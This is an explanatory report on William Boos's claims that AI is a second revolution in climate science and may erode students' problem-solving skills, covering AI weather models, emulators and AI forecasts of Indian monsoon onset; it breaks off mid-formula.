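# William Boos's warning that AI could erode students' problem-solving skills

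## What William Boos said and what his two claims mean

William Boos is a professor of atmospheric science at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies monsoons and other tropical weather and helps build forecasts with artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 he told the Future of Climate conference that AI is a "second revolution" in climate science. He also warned that students who rely on AI might lose important problem-solving skills. Problem-solving skills are the ability to set up, solve and check an unfamiliar problem without being given the method. Scientists use them to answer questions that no textbook covers, and universities try to build them through problem sets, programming exercises and research projects.

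No fuller account of the talk was available in early December 2026. It is unclear where Boos spoke, who organised the conference, who was in the audience, why he holds either view, or whether he proposed a remedy. Only the phrase "second revolution" and the gist of the warning are on record, so few conclusions can be drawn from his exact wording. Both claims are still specific enough to test against other evidence.

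Universities were already debating the same concern that month. On September 19, The Star's *MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender.'* (2026) covered a warning from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described university leaders as "all over the map" about how to respond. Five days later, *‘Cognitive surrender’* (Carapezza, 2026), a story for the Boston broadcaster GBH, reported that AI is forcing colleges to reconsider what they want students to learn and how to measure it. Nothing on record connects Boos's remarks to either story.

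### Boos's background

Boos earned undergraduate degrees in physics and mathematics from the State University of New York at Binghamton and a doctorate in atmospheric science from MIT in 2008, according to Harvard University's *Bill Boos*, a profile of him as a former environmental fellow. In his thesis, he studied why the summer monsoon rains start, and the prevailing winds reverse, much more abruptly than a linear explanation allows. After the Harvard fellowship, he was at Yale from 2010 to 2017 and then moved to Berkeley, according to Academic Tree's *William R. Boos*, an entry in an online database of researchers' careers.

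*William Boos*, a short biography from the Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute, describes his research as a combination of theory, analysis of observations and numerical modelling. He teaches courses on atmospheric dynamics, climate and extreme weather, and advises Berkeley's Climate Science minor. He is a faculty scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and an editor of the *Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences*.

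Boos collaborates with the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a University of Chicago project whose AI-based forecast of the monsoon's arrival went to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. He told Marcou (2026), in *The rains are coming*, that the chance to widen access to this kind of forecasting drew him to the work. The warning about students therefore comes from someone who both builds the technology and teaches. But his expertise bears more directly on the first claim than on the second, because he studies the atmosphere. Researchers in a different field study how students learn, using their own experiments.

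### Weather and climate

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular time and place, such as the rain over Houston next Tuesday. Climate is the statistics of weather over decades, such as how often Houston gets a foot of rain in a day. Scientists predict the two in different ways, and one kind of prediction can undergo a "revolution" without the other.

A weather forecast depends mainly on initial conditions, meaning today's temperatures, winds, pressure and humidity. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in them grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and count how often each outcome occurs. A climate projection estimates the statistics of weather decades ahead under assumed emissions, not the weather on a given day. It depends mainly on boundary conditions, such as the amount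 of carbon dioxide in the air, which set the range of possible weather. Similarly, someone who knows how a die is loaded can predict the average of a thousand rolls but not any single roll.

The climate scientist Tiffany Shaw used this distinction in March 2026, in slides hosted by the Becker Friedman Institute (2026), an economics institute at the University of Chicago. She credited AI with a "2nd revolution in weather forecasting" from 2018 to the present. She dated the first from 1950 to 2000, when forecasters learned to compute the weather from physics. She was more guarded about climate, where predictions had succeeded globally but it was unclear how far they could succeed for single regions. Regional projections are uncertain because models contain errors, future emissions are unknown, and the climate varies on its own. Shaw noted that researchers had quantified this uncertainty but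 had never calibrated it against observations.

Shaw's phrase is close to Boos's, but with "weather forecasting" in place of "climate science". Boos may or may not have intended the difference, but it matters for judging the claim. Forecasters can check a three-day forecast after three days, and they do this thousands of times a year, but nobody can check a projection for 2080 that way.

A warmer climate also contains weather that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the data a model was trained on. Busiek, writing for the University of California's newsroom, describes an experiment that tested how an AI model handles such weather. Ashesh Chattopadhyay, an applied mathematician at UC Santa Cruz, and his colleagues removed every hurricane stronger than Category 2 from decades of observations, then trained a version of the weather forecasting model FourCastNet on the rest. When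 they gave it atmospheric conditions that they knew would produce a Category 5 hurricane within days, it forecast a storm that peaked at Category 2. The experiment covered one model and one type of event, and Chattopadhyay's group has since been working on a fix, but it gives a concrete reason why a model that forecasts ordinary weather well may not do so in a changed climate.

Other accounts from 2026 agree that climate projection is harder for AI than weather forecasting. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Climate Scientists Use Artificial Intelligence?* lists working uses of AI, such as early wildfire detection and advice to farmers, but describes predicting a future climate as difficult. In November, Gavin (2026) wrote in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that the field was moving so fast that his own review from two years earlier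 "might as well be prehistory", though some directions were going slower than expected and others were struggling. On this evidence, "second revolution" fairly describes weather forecasting, while the change in climate projection is under way but uneven.

### Two kinds of AI

"AI" is such a loose term in climate science that Tandon (2026), in *Experts*, asked ten specialists from different climate-related fields what they use AI for. Boos's two claims mostly concern two different technologies.

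The forecasting revolution rests on AI weather models. These are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that are tuned during training to fit examples. They are trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. FourCastNet was trained on about 40 years of weather from ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It takes in a grid of numbers for temperature, wind and so on, and produces another such grid. Pedram Hassanzadeh, who works with Boos at the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, dates the revolution to early 2022, four years later than Shaw does, when two papers showed that a neural network could roughly match the best physics-based models. Hassanzadeh says that a trained network can run 100,000 times faster than a physics-based forecast, and can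 do so on a laptop.

Students who use AI for homework mostly use large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which are trained on text and can answer questions and write prose and code. Unlike AI weather models, they can produce a worked solution to a physics problem that a student pastes in, or write a program that draws a graph the student describes.

The two technologies also take over different work. AI weather models replace calculations that students never did by hand. Supercomputers did them, spending hours on equations that Busiek numbers in the trillions. A large language model can replace the student's own work. Suppose a climate instructor asks students how much more rain would fall worldwide if the Earth warmed by 3°C. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so many students would compound that over three degrees and answer a little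 over 20 percent. The better answer is nearer 6 percent, because condensing vapour releases heat and the atmosphere can radiate away only a little more heat for each degree of warming, which limits the rain. To reach that answer alone, a student has to doubt a plausible result, look for a different limit and redo the calculation, whereas a student who asks a language model gets the right figure and the explanation in seconds.

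Good AI forecasts are therefore almost no evidence about what happens to students, because FourCastNet could be excellent whether students are learning well or badly.

The separation is not complete, though. Running physics-based models takes a highly skilled workforce as well as a supercomputer, and if AI weather models make those people less necessary, fewer students may learn how the older models work. Researchers are also combining the two technologies. UC San Diego's *New AI agent could transform how scientists study weather and climate* says that AI weather models cannot describe their findings in plain language or reason about text such as weather bulletins. The university's researchers built a system called Zephyrus to address both problems. Zephyrus is an AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. In late September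 2026, researchers and engineers met in New York to discuss such agents in climate science. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) describes systems that plan, write and run code and revise their own results with limited human oversight. A student can hand such a tool much more than a homework problem, because it can also attempt steps of a first research project such as choosing the data, writing the analysis and noticing that a result looks wrong.

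### The warning as a chain of steps

"Students who rely on AI might lose important problem-solving skills" packs several claims into one sentence. Spelled out, the warning needs all of the following to hold:

1. AI does a task that the student would otherwise have done. Asking for a finished solution meets this condition. Solving the problem first and then asking the AI to look for mistakes mostly does not.
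2. The student practises less as a result. This is likely but not automatic, since a student could spend the time saved on harder problems.
3. The skill does not form, or it fades. A first-year student has little skill to lose, so the danger there is that it never develops. For a doctoral student or a working scientist the danger is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the task.
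4. Science suffers, because it still needs people with the skill. Few people today can extract a square root by hand, and science is no worse for it.

Each step needs different evidence. Surveys and usage logs can show what students hand over to AI, and records of study time can show whether they practise less. Finding out whether they have formed the skill requires an unassisted test, meaning a later test without AI. Assisted performance, meaning how well someone does while the AI is available, is not enough, because a student can hand in perfect work and have learned nothing. The last step concerns the future of research more than the psychology of learning, and no classroom experiment can decide it.

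A chain like this is less likely to hold than its plausible steps suggest. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone can accept that students practise less and still reject the conclusion, and two sceptics of the warning may reject different steps.

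"Might lose" is also a much weaker claim than "will lose". It requires only that the loss can happen in realistic conditions and does happen to some students, whereas "will lose" means that reliance normally ends in loss. One well-run experiment in which AI users later did worse alone would be enough to support "might" but not to prove "will". If they did equally well, that would be evidence against "will" but wouldn't refute "might". Since almost nothing could refute "might", it is more useful to ask how many students lose how much skill, after what kind of use, and for how long. The claim also covers only students who "rely" on AI, which excludes those who consult a language model now and then and may exclude those whose course restricts the model to giving hints.

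Boos's two claims are connected. The more scientific work AI can do, the more a student can hand over to it, and the more likely the student is never to develop some skills. A deep enough revolution might also make that loss less harmful, because science could need fewer people who can do the work unaided. How much less harmful depends on whether people still have to check what AI produces, and on whether someone who has never solved such problems can do the checking.

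## How AI changed weather and climate forecasting

Boos called AI the second revolution. The first is usually considered to be numerical weather prediction, which uses a computer to forecast the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric physics step by step. The meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues made the first such forecasts in 1950 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

A modern forecast begins with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. These leave gaps and contain errors, so forecasting centres blend them with a recent short-range forecast, a step called data assimilation. The result, called an analysis, is an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in every box of a three-dimensional grid around the globe. Centres produce a new global analysis only every six hours, and each one takes time to compute. According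 to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's newest forecasting model, the latest analysis is therefore always 6 to 12 hours old.

The computer then applies the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to every box to work out how fast each quantity is changing, and uses those rates to calculate the values a few minutes later. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second and the air 100 kilometres upwind is 2°C colder. If nothing else affects the temperature, the box cools by 0.0002°C every second, or 0.12°C in a ten-minute step. The computer does this calculation, and many harder ones, for every box and then starts again from the new values. A ten-day forecast takes 1,440 ten-minute steps.

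Halving the width of a model's grid boxes quadruples their number, and the time steps usually have to be halved too, or the calculation becomes unstable, so the amount of computation rises about eightfold. Even the finest global grids are too coarse to represent individual clouds and gusts. Modellers represent their average effect with approximate formulas called parameterisations, which are a major source of error.

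Forecasts made this way improved by about one day per decade, according to a 2015 review that Rasp and colleagues cite. A five-day forecast became as accurate as a four-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

This is the first of the two revolutions that Shaw describes in *Predicting climate change*. Shaw's phrase for the second was already in use. *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), quotes "second revolution in weather forecasting" from a 2025 paper by Pasche and colleagues. Boos's phrase is wider in scope but otherwise fits this usage, if he had the same sequence in mind.

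### How an AI weather model works

A standard AI weather model contains none of the equations above. Its developers start with decades of snapshots from a reanalysis, usually ERA5. A grid with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points. WeatherNext 3 takes in six quantities at 13 heights, plus 12 others such as sea-level pressure and cloud cover, so one snapshot on that grid contains more than 90 million numbers.

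Write x(t) for one snapshot and x(t+1) for the next, usually six hours later. The model is a function f that takes the two latest snapshots and returns a prediction of the next one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1))

Two snapshots are more useful than one because the difference between them shows which way the weather is moving. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, that many models predict only the change since the last snapshot and add it to that snapshot. This gives the network less to learn, since the atmosphere changes little between six in the morning and noon.

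At first the adjustable numbers inside f are random and its predictions are useless. During training, a program compares each prediction with the snapshot that actually came next and measures the error:

Error = Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − aᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted value at grid point i and aᵢ is the actual value. The weight wᵢ is the cosine of the point's latitude, so a point at 60° north counts half as much as one on the equator. This corrects for grid points being closer together near the poles, where each represents a smaller area. The program works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next example. After enough rounds, f can make good six-hour forecasts for dates that were not in the training data.

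To forecast further ahead, the program feeds its output back in as input. Doug McNeall, who leads data-driven climate modelling at the UK Met Office, told Tandon that the models reach two weeks ahead this way. A 15-day forecast takes 60 passes of six hours each, and errors carry over from each pass to the next. Developers therefore often train the model on several passes in a row in the final stage of training, which penalises predictions that look good at six hours but go wrong later.

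This procedure does not enforce conservation of mass or energy, so the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the predictions "technically un-physical". The networks do learn some real structure, though. Beucler and colleagues describe a model called FuXi-S2S that predicted the extreme rain behind Pakistan's 2022 floods earlier than the European physics-based system did. When its developers traced the forecast back through the network to see which sea temperatures had influenced it most, they found patterns in the central Pacific and western Indian Ocean that meteorologists already knew drove the event.

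### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with equal chances, and none on the other. A forecast of 40 mm for A and none for B is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong at both towns, with a squared error of 40² + 40² = 3,200, so its average squared error is 1,600. A forecast of 20 mm for each town always has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though the storm cannot drop 20 mm on both towns.

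The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is generally the average of all possible outcomes. Six hours ahead, those outcomes are nearly identical, so their average looks like real weather, but after a week they differ so widely that the average is smooth. This smoothing does little harm to forecasts of where large weather systems will be, but it reduces the predicted intensity of the heaviest rain and strongest winds, which people most need warning about.

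The remedy is to train the model to produce an ensemble. The program adds random numbers to the network's input, so that each run gives a different forecast, and scores the whole set with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ × average |member − other member|

A lower score is better. The first term is smaller when members are close to what happened. The second lowers the score when members differ from one another, which keeps the set from collapsing onto the average. In the storm example, an ensemble whose members all give 20 mm scores 20 at each town. A large ensemble with the storm over A in half its members and over B in the other half scores about 20 − 10 = 10. Each of its members is a realistic storm, and the split between them shows the forecaster that the location is uncertain.

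WeatherNext 3 and the European centre's AI ensemble both use versions of this score. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, starts each forecast from random noise and refines it over many passes, which gives sharp results but takes longer. Beucler and colleagues point out two remaining weaknesses. Developers usually apply the score to each place separately, so a model can give the right chance of rain for each of two neighbouring towns but the wrong chance that it rains in both at once. And in some models trained on reanalysis, small differences at the start fail to grow as they do in the real atmosphere.

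### Cost and accuracy in 2026

Once trained, AI models need little computing time to produce a forecast. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), an announcement of its cyclone model, reports that one 15-day forecast takes under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. The company used that speed to increase the number of scenarios per storm from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, enough to capture outcomes with a probability of well under 1 percent. Beucler and colleagues note that AI models are fast partly because they move forward in steps of hours, while physics-based models use steps of minutes, and because they compute only the quantities their users want. They also warn that published speeds are hard to compare, because developers report them for different hardware and different levels of detail.

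Google launched WeatherNext 3 on September 3, 2026. Most AI weather models start from an analysis alone, but this one also uses satellite images about an hour old, so it can issue a new forecast every hour. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Maps and the Gemini app among products that now use it.

Rasp and colleagues trained a version of the model on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on the weather of 2024. Its short-range temperature forecasts for airport weather stations excluded from the training data had up to 40 percent less error than those of the European physics-based ensemble, long the standard in the field. Its rain forecasts improved on earlier global models by up to 60 percent when checked against a satellite product, 30 percent against US radar and 10 percent against rain gauges. The gauges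 are the more convincing test because the training data included the satellite product. In the upper atmosphere, the model gained about six hours of lead time over WeatherNext 2, released a little over a year earlier. At the old pace of one day per decade, that gain would have taken two and a half years.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an AI system, called AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. William Collins, a professor of AI for climate science at the University of East Anglia, told Tandon that the AI forecasts are now part of the centre's official output and that such systems compete with the best physics-based models in the world. The centre upgraded the AIFS ensemble in May 2026. Over six weeks that July and August, Rasp and colleagues found WeatherNext 3 roughly 10 percent more accurate than AIFS in the upper atmosphere during the first forecast week.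 Google's own researchers ran this short trial, and they acknowledge that part of their model's larger lead near the surface came from the choice of reference data.

In August 2026, DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that their cyclone model's three-day forecasts of a storm's track and wind strength were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Hurricanes had looked like a harder case because, although winds across thousands of kilometres steer a storm, its strength depends on processes near the core that forecasters had thought only a very fine grid could capture. DeepMind trained the model on global weather together with the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model works on a 28-kilometre grid, and the company describes why it succeeds at that resolution as an open research question.

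In live forecasts during the 2025 hurricane season, DeepMind's model was the best of 11 and the US National Weather Service's physics-based model was the worst, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025). Through September 6, 2026, DeepMind's model beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by up to 30 percent at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On storm strength it only matched the center, and a corrected blend of several models did better than either. Its forecasts also changed more from one run to the next, which is a drawback for officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

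Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, compared the rival systems' forecasts of October's Hurricane Isaias. Three days out, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall in Florida to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. The season had 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific, according to Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*. That is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation after a second strong year.

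Simple statistical methods sometimes forecast storms as well as AI models do, or better. Local 10 reports that the European centre's AI model predicted hurricane strength less accurately than a plain average of past storms. In August 2026 the centre added a light statistical correction, which cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for tropical cyclone forecasts, reports a similar result for Pangu-Weather, an early AI model. Its raw forecasts of storm strength were poor, but with a well-designed correction they matched or beat those of far more sophisticated models.

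These gains in accuracy and efficiency justify calling AI weather forecasting a revolution, but it still depends on the first revolution, physics-based modelling. Physics-based models produce the reanalyses that developers use to train AI models and nearly all the analyses that forecasts start from. Beucler and colleagues therefore argue that if physics-based modelling declined, AI forecasts would decline too. The two also work well together. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites a study of the North China floods of July 2023 in which researchers fed Pangu-Weather's global forecast into a detailed regional physics model. They got useful warnings of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when they used an American physics-based global forecast.

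### Weather outside the training data

A model can be accurate on average and still forecast the rarest events poorly. The experiment that withheld the strongest hurricanes from FourCastNet suggested that AI weather models cannot extrapolate to storms stronger than those in their training data. In a 2026 study with similar results, Zhang and colleagues tested how well three AI models forecast later events that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues' summary, the AI models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much, and they did worse the further an event went beyond the old record. The European centre's physics-based model did better.

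Van Velthoven and colleagues doubt that this shows a failure to extrapolate. All three models gave single forecasts, which tend towards the average for the reason explained above, and any average looks bad when judged only on extreme events. For example, the best possible average forecast for each of 1,000 days might be 36°C, with actual temperatures scattered a few degrees either side. On the days that reached 40°C, the forecast would be at least 4°C too low, even though nobody could have made a better average forecast. It would be fairer to test whether an ensemble gives record-breaking weather a sensible probability, counting false alarms as well as misses.

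They tested four AI ensembles on that question, using records broken over land in 2022. The AI ensembles beat the European physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time. When records were broken by larger margins, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found the same for heat in every region they examined and confirmed it with station measurements.

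Results still depend heavily on the scoring method. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compared single forecasts under several scores and found that the physics-based model predicts record events much more often than the AI models. It scores better when only events that happened are counted, while the AI models generally score better when the method penalizes false alarms more than misses, although the forecasts contained similar amounts of information. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that rankings of single forecasts could reverse when they changed only the dataset used as the truth. On present evidence, AI ensembles are ahead for extreme heat, but the results for wind are less clear. Extreme rain is largely untested, at least for WeatherNext 3. Rasp and colleagues stopped at 4 mm in six hours because heavier falls were too rare to score reliably.

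A later finding complicates the hurricane experiment. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as any event in the training data for the region, yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The study, summarised in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, attributes their success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. A global model can apply what it learned over one region to another, which the researchers call "translocation", so it may be able to forecast an event that has no precedent where it occurs.

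This also explains why the two results are consistent. Dubai's rain had counterparts elsewhere, whereas the hurricane experiment removed the strongest storms everywhere. Translocation should therefore help with many local records in today's climate, but it cannot help with weather that has not yet occurred anywhere, which a much warmer world may produce.

### Why climate is harder

Scientists have no observations from the future to check a projection against or to train a neural network on. Collins told Tandon that finding substitute data is the central challenge for AI in climate research.

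A network trained on the observed record may also be unable to separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of sea temperature, because the two have risen together. Their effects differ because carbon dioxide, besides warming the planet, directly changes how clouds lose heat. Beucler and colleagues give geoengineering as a case where the two could stop rising together. If someone cooled the Earth artificially while carbon dioxide stayed high, a network trained only on data in which both rose could give badly wrong answers.

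Shaw's slides also describe AI emulators as "trained on the weather task, asked to predict the climate task". Training rewards accuracy over hours or days, but a climate projection needs the right statistics over decades, and the version of a model that is best at short-term forecasts may not be the best at long-term statistics. According to Beucler and colleagues, many AI weather models drift into unrealistic climates or break down after several months of simulated time.

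Beucler and colleagues report that after about ten days, AI models built for weather often do worse than climatology, a forecast of the typical weather for the time of year based on past records. Models designed for longer ranges do better. FuXi-S2S extended useful forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that travels eastward and affects weather worldwide, from 30 days to 36. In the European centre's 2025 contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, some of the strongest entries applied statistical corrections to AI or physics-based output.

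A project called AIMIP has tested AI models by giving them observed sea temperatures from 1979 to 2024 and having them simulate the atmosphere. Several reproduced the atmosphere's main features and its response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. But some underestimated the warming trend, and the models' results diverged when the organisers raised sea temperatures uniformly as a crude stand-in for a hotter world.

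### Emulators and hybrids

To make up for the missing data, researchers can use a physics-based climate model to simulate a world with four times today's carbon dioxide, then train a neural network on the results. "Emulator" usually means a fast AI model trained to imitate a slower physics-based one, though Shaw also uses the term for AI weather models. McNeall told Tandon that this approach is more promising than relying on data alone, because it keeps the physical understanding that gives people confidence in projections.

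The best-documented example is ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI. It uses a grid of about one degree and six-hour time steps. Beucler and colleagues, several of whom work on ACE, report that an early version took two and a half days to train on four chips and could simulate about 800 years per day on one chip. Its successor, ACE2, runs about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates and uses about 1/700 of the energy.

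ACE has passed some demanding tests and failed others. Researchers coupled one version to a simple ocean and trained it on simulated climates with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. By interpolating between these levels, it reproduced the climate at tripled carbon dioxide, including the change in extreme rain, though that climate was not in its training data. The same version failed when the researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly. The ocean warms slowly and should have delayed the atmosphere's warming, but the emulated atmosphere reached its final hot state within about 90 days and violated conservation of energy. The training data had included high carbon dioxide only in climates that had already settled, with warm seas.

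To fix the emulator, the team added training simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied independently. The new version separated their effects much better, with about 25 percent fewer training samples. People had to understand the physics to work out why the emulator had failed and to design training data that would prevent the failure.

Even a perfect emulator is only as accurate as the climate model it imitates. Physics-based models disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and an emulator of any one of them reproduces that model's answer. An emulator can therefore match its model closely in tests and still be wrong about the Earth.

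Hybrid models keep some of the physics. NeuralGCM, developed at Google, solves the equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network in place of the parameterisations. Its developers wrote the solver so that they could train the network and the equations as one system. This let them adjust the network directly against satellite measurements of rain, which has a daily cycle that is hard to reproduce with conventional models. In principle, a hybrid uses learning where the physics is weakest and relies on the equations for the conservation laws.

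In another hybrid model, the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) uses a neural network to learn how snow depth and reflectivity depend on temperature and humidity, because today's climates, from the Arctic to subtropical mountain slopes, probably cover the conditions snow will be exposed to in a warmer world. CliMA calculates the effect of carbon dioxide on radiation from physics, because there are no observations across a comparable range of carbon dioxide levels.

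### How far "revolution" holds for climate

Climate science has a good record without AI. Shaw's slides list predictions that physics-based models made decades before anyone observed the results, including that the lower atmosphere would warm while the upper atmosphere cooled, and that the Arctic would warm most. The slides also quote the climate modeller David Randall, who said of 60 years of work, "We've gotten better at doing pretty much the same thing," which suggests there is room for a revolution.

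There is also some need for a new approach to climate modeling. Heat waves in Western Europe have warmed three and a half to four times as fast as the global average, and the models in Shaw's comparison do not capture this. Physics-based models have also got the humidity trend wrong over the US Southwest since 1981. An AI emulator came closer to the observations, and Shaw calls such emulators "a completely new paradigm". Researchers are still testing whether it got the right answer for the right reason. Even if it did, one recent trend in one region is weak evidence, because a model trained on recent decades might match those decades without being able to project future ones.

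The larger change so far is in computing cost. SamudrACE, which couples ACE2 to an AI model of the ocean, can simulate about 1,500 years a day on a single chip. If such systems can be made to work under rising carbon dioxide, Beucler and colleagues expect them to produce large sets of projections for less than 1 percent of the present cost. This would let scientists separate the effect of emissions from natural variation far more thoroughly. As of October 2026, SamudrACE had learned only a preindustrial climate without rising carbon dioxide, and its El Niños came about every three years, more regularly than in the model it imitates. Boos's phrase is therefore better read as a prediction when applied to climate projection.

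## Boos's AI forecasts of the Indian monsoon

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent 38 million Indian farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would begin where they lived. Boos planned the research behind the forecast with Hassanzadeh and two University of Chicago economists, Amir Jina and the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer. They used general-purpose AI weather models that had not been trained to predict the monsoon's arrival.

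### Why the start of the rains matters

Much of India's farmland gets nearly all its water from a rainy season of about four months. A farmer without irrigation who sows after the first downpour may lose the crop if two dry weeks follow. But waiting shortens the growing season, which can rule out valuable crops such as cotton. Boos told Marcou that planting at the wrong time can cost a farmer a large part of their savings. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate from historical data that a three-week delay in the monsoon reduces rice yields by 2.7 to 4.5 percent and cotton yields by 6.9 to 11.5 percent.

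The India Meteorological Department has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, normally around June 1. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arrival date in Kerala has little correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of India, which makes it a poor guide for farmers elsewhere. The department's public forecasts of the monsoon's advance across the country reached only one to three days ahead.

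To forecast local onset, the team first had to define it. They started from a definition that the climate researchers Vincent Moron and Andrew Robertson had designed for agriculture. Onset is the first day of a five-day wet spell that meets two conditions:

- The five days bring at least as much rain as a typical wet spell at that location.
- No ten-day period in the following 30 days has less than 5 mm of rain in total.

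The dry-spell condition excludes false starts that would kill seedlings, but it makes forecasting much harder. Predicting onset 15 days ahead requires forecasting rainfall for 45 days, which no current model can do.

To compare models, the researchers therefore replaced the dry-spell condition with a date, counting only wet spells after June 2, the median date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala since 1901. This removed about 74 percent of false starts but also excluded genuine onsets in May. For the forecasts sent to farmers, they restored the dry-spell condition and counted only rain after the monsoon's declared arrival in Kerala that year. Farmers had said in focus groups that they did not generally regard April or May rain as monsoon rain.

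### Comparing the models

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, published by Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues in February 2026, compared seven models. Six were AI models: the European centre's AIFS; Google's GraphCast, GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM; and FuXi and FuXi-S2S from China's Fudan University. The seventh was IFS, the European centre's physics-based system.

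Monsoon onset happens once a year, so the main test period, 2019 to 2024, included only six onsets at each location. Because the AI models were fast, the researchers could add forecasts for 1965 to 1978, which most of the models had not been trained on. India has good rain-gauge records from that time, although the starting conditions for the forecasts were less accurate before satellites.

The researchers started a forecast twice a week from early May until the rains came. Many evaluations start a few days before an event known to have occurred, which makes false alarms hard to detect. The researchers compared the predicted dates with rain-gauge data in boxes about 400 km wide. Ten of these boxes cover the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India.

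Up to 15 days ahead, most models' predicted onset dates were about two days more accurate than the historical average date. The models also missed fewer onsets and gave about as many false alarms. At 16 to 30 days, most models were no better than the historical average, although IFS and GenCast did better than it up to about three weeks ahead. The longer forecasts compared better with the historical average when the researchers included the older years, mainly because that average was about a day less accurate in that sample.

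For the models that produce ensembles, the researchers graded the probability of onset in each five-day window with the Brier score, among other measures:

Brier score = Σ (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the window in which the rains began and 0 for the others, and a lower score is better. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a forecast gives a 10 percent chance of onset in days 1–5, 50 percent in days 6–10, 30 percent in days 11–15 and 10 percent later. If the rains begin on day 8, it scores 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36. A baseline that gives every window 25 percent scores 0.75. The skill score is 1 − 0.36/0.75, or 52 percent. If the rains begin on day 3 instead, the forecast scores 1.16 and its skill is −55 percent, worse than the baseline. (The published scores also average over the windows and adjust for the size of the ensemble.)

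IFS, GenCast and NeuralGCM all beat the historical baseline over 15 days, and some models had skill out to about three weeks. Nobody can usefully predict individual rainstorms that far ahead, but Masiwal and colleagues explain that monsoon onset is easier to predict because it is a shift of the whole region's atmosphere from a dry state to a wet one. But all the ensembles were overconfident, with onset occurring less often than their probabilities implied.

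The team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM for the 2025 forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, the project announcement from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, describes the two as consistently better than the other models. But in their paper, Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure and in every region, and that the sample was too small for a definitive ranking. The team based much of its choice on practical concerns. GenCast performed as well as any model over the combined test years but needed roughly 100 times as much computing time. FuXi sometimes predicted no onset for an entire summer, GraphCast lacked skill at longer range, and the team could not run FuXi-S2S in real time.

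### Combining the models with past rainfall

A fixed historical average is an unrealistic picture of what a farmer expects. If the rains usually come by mid-June and the fields are still dry on June 26, the farmer knows that onset has yet to happen. The team therefore built an "evolving-expectations" model, which takes the historical distribution of onset dates and removes the dates that have already passed:

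P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(onset after today)

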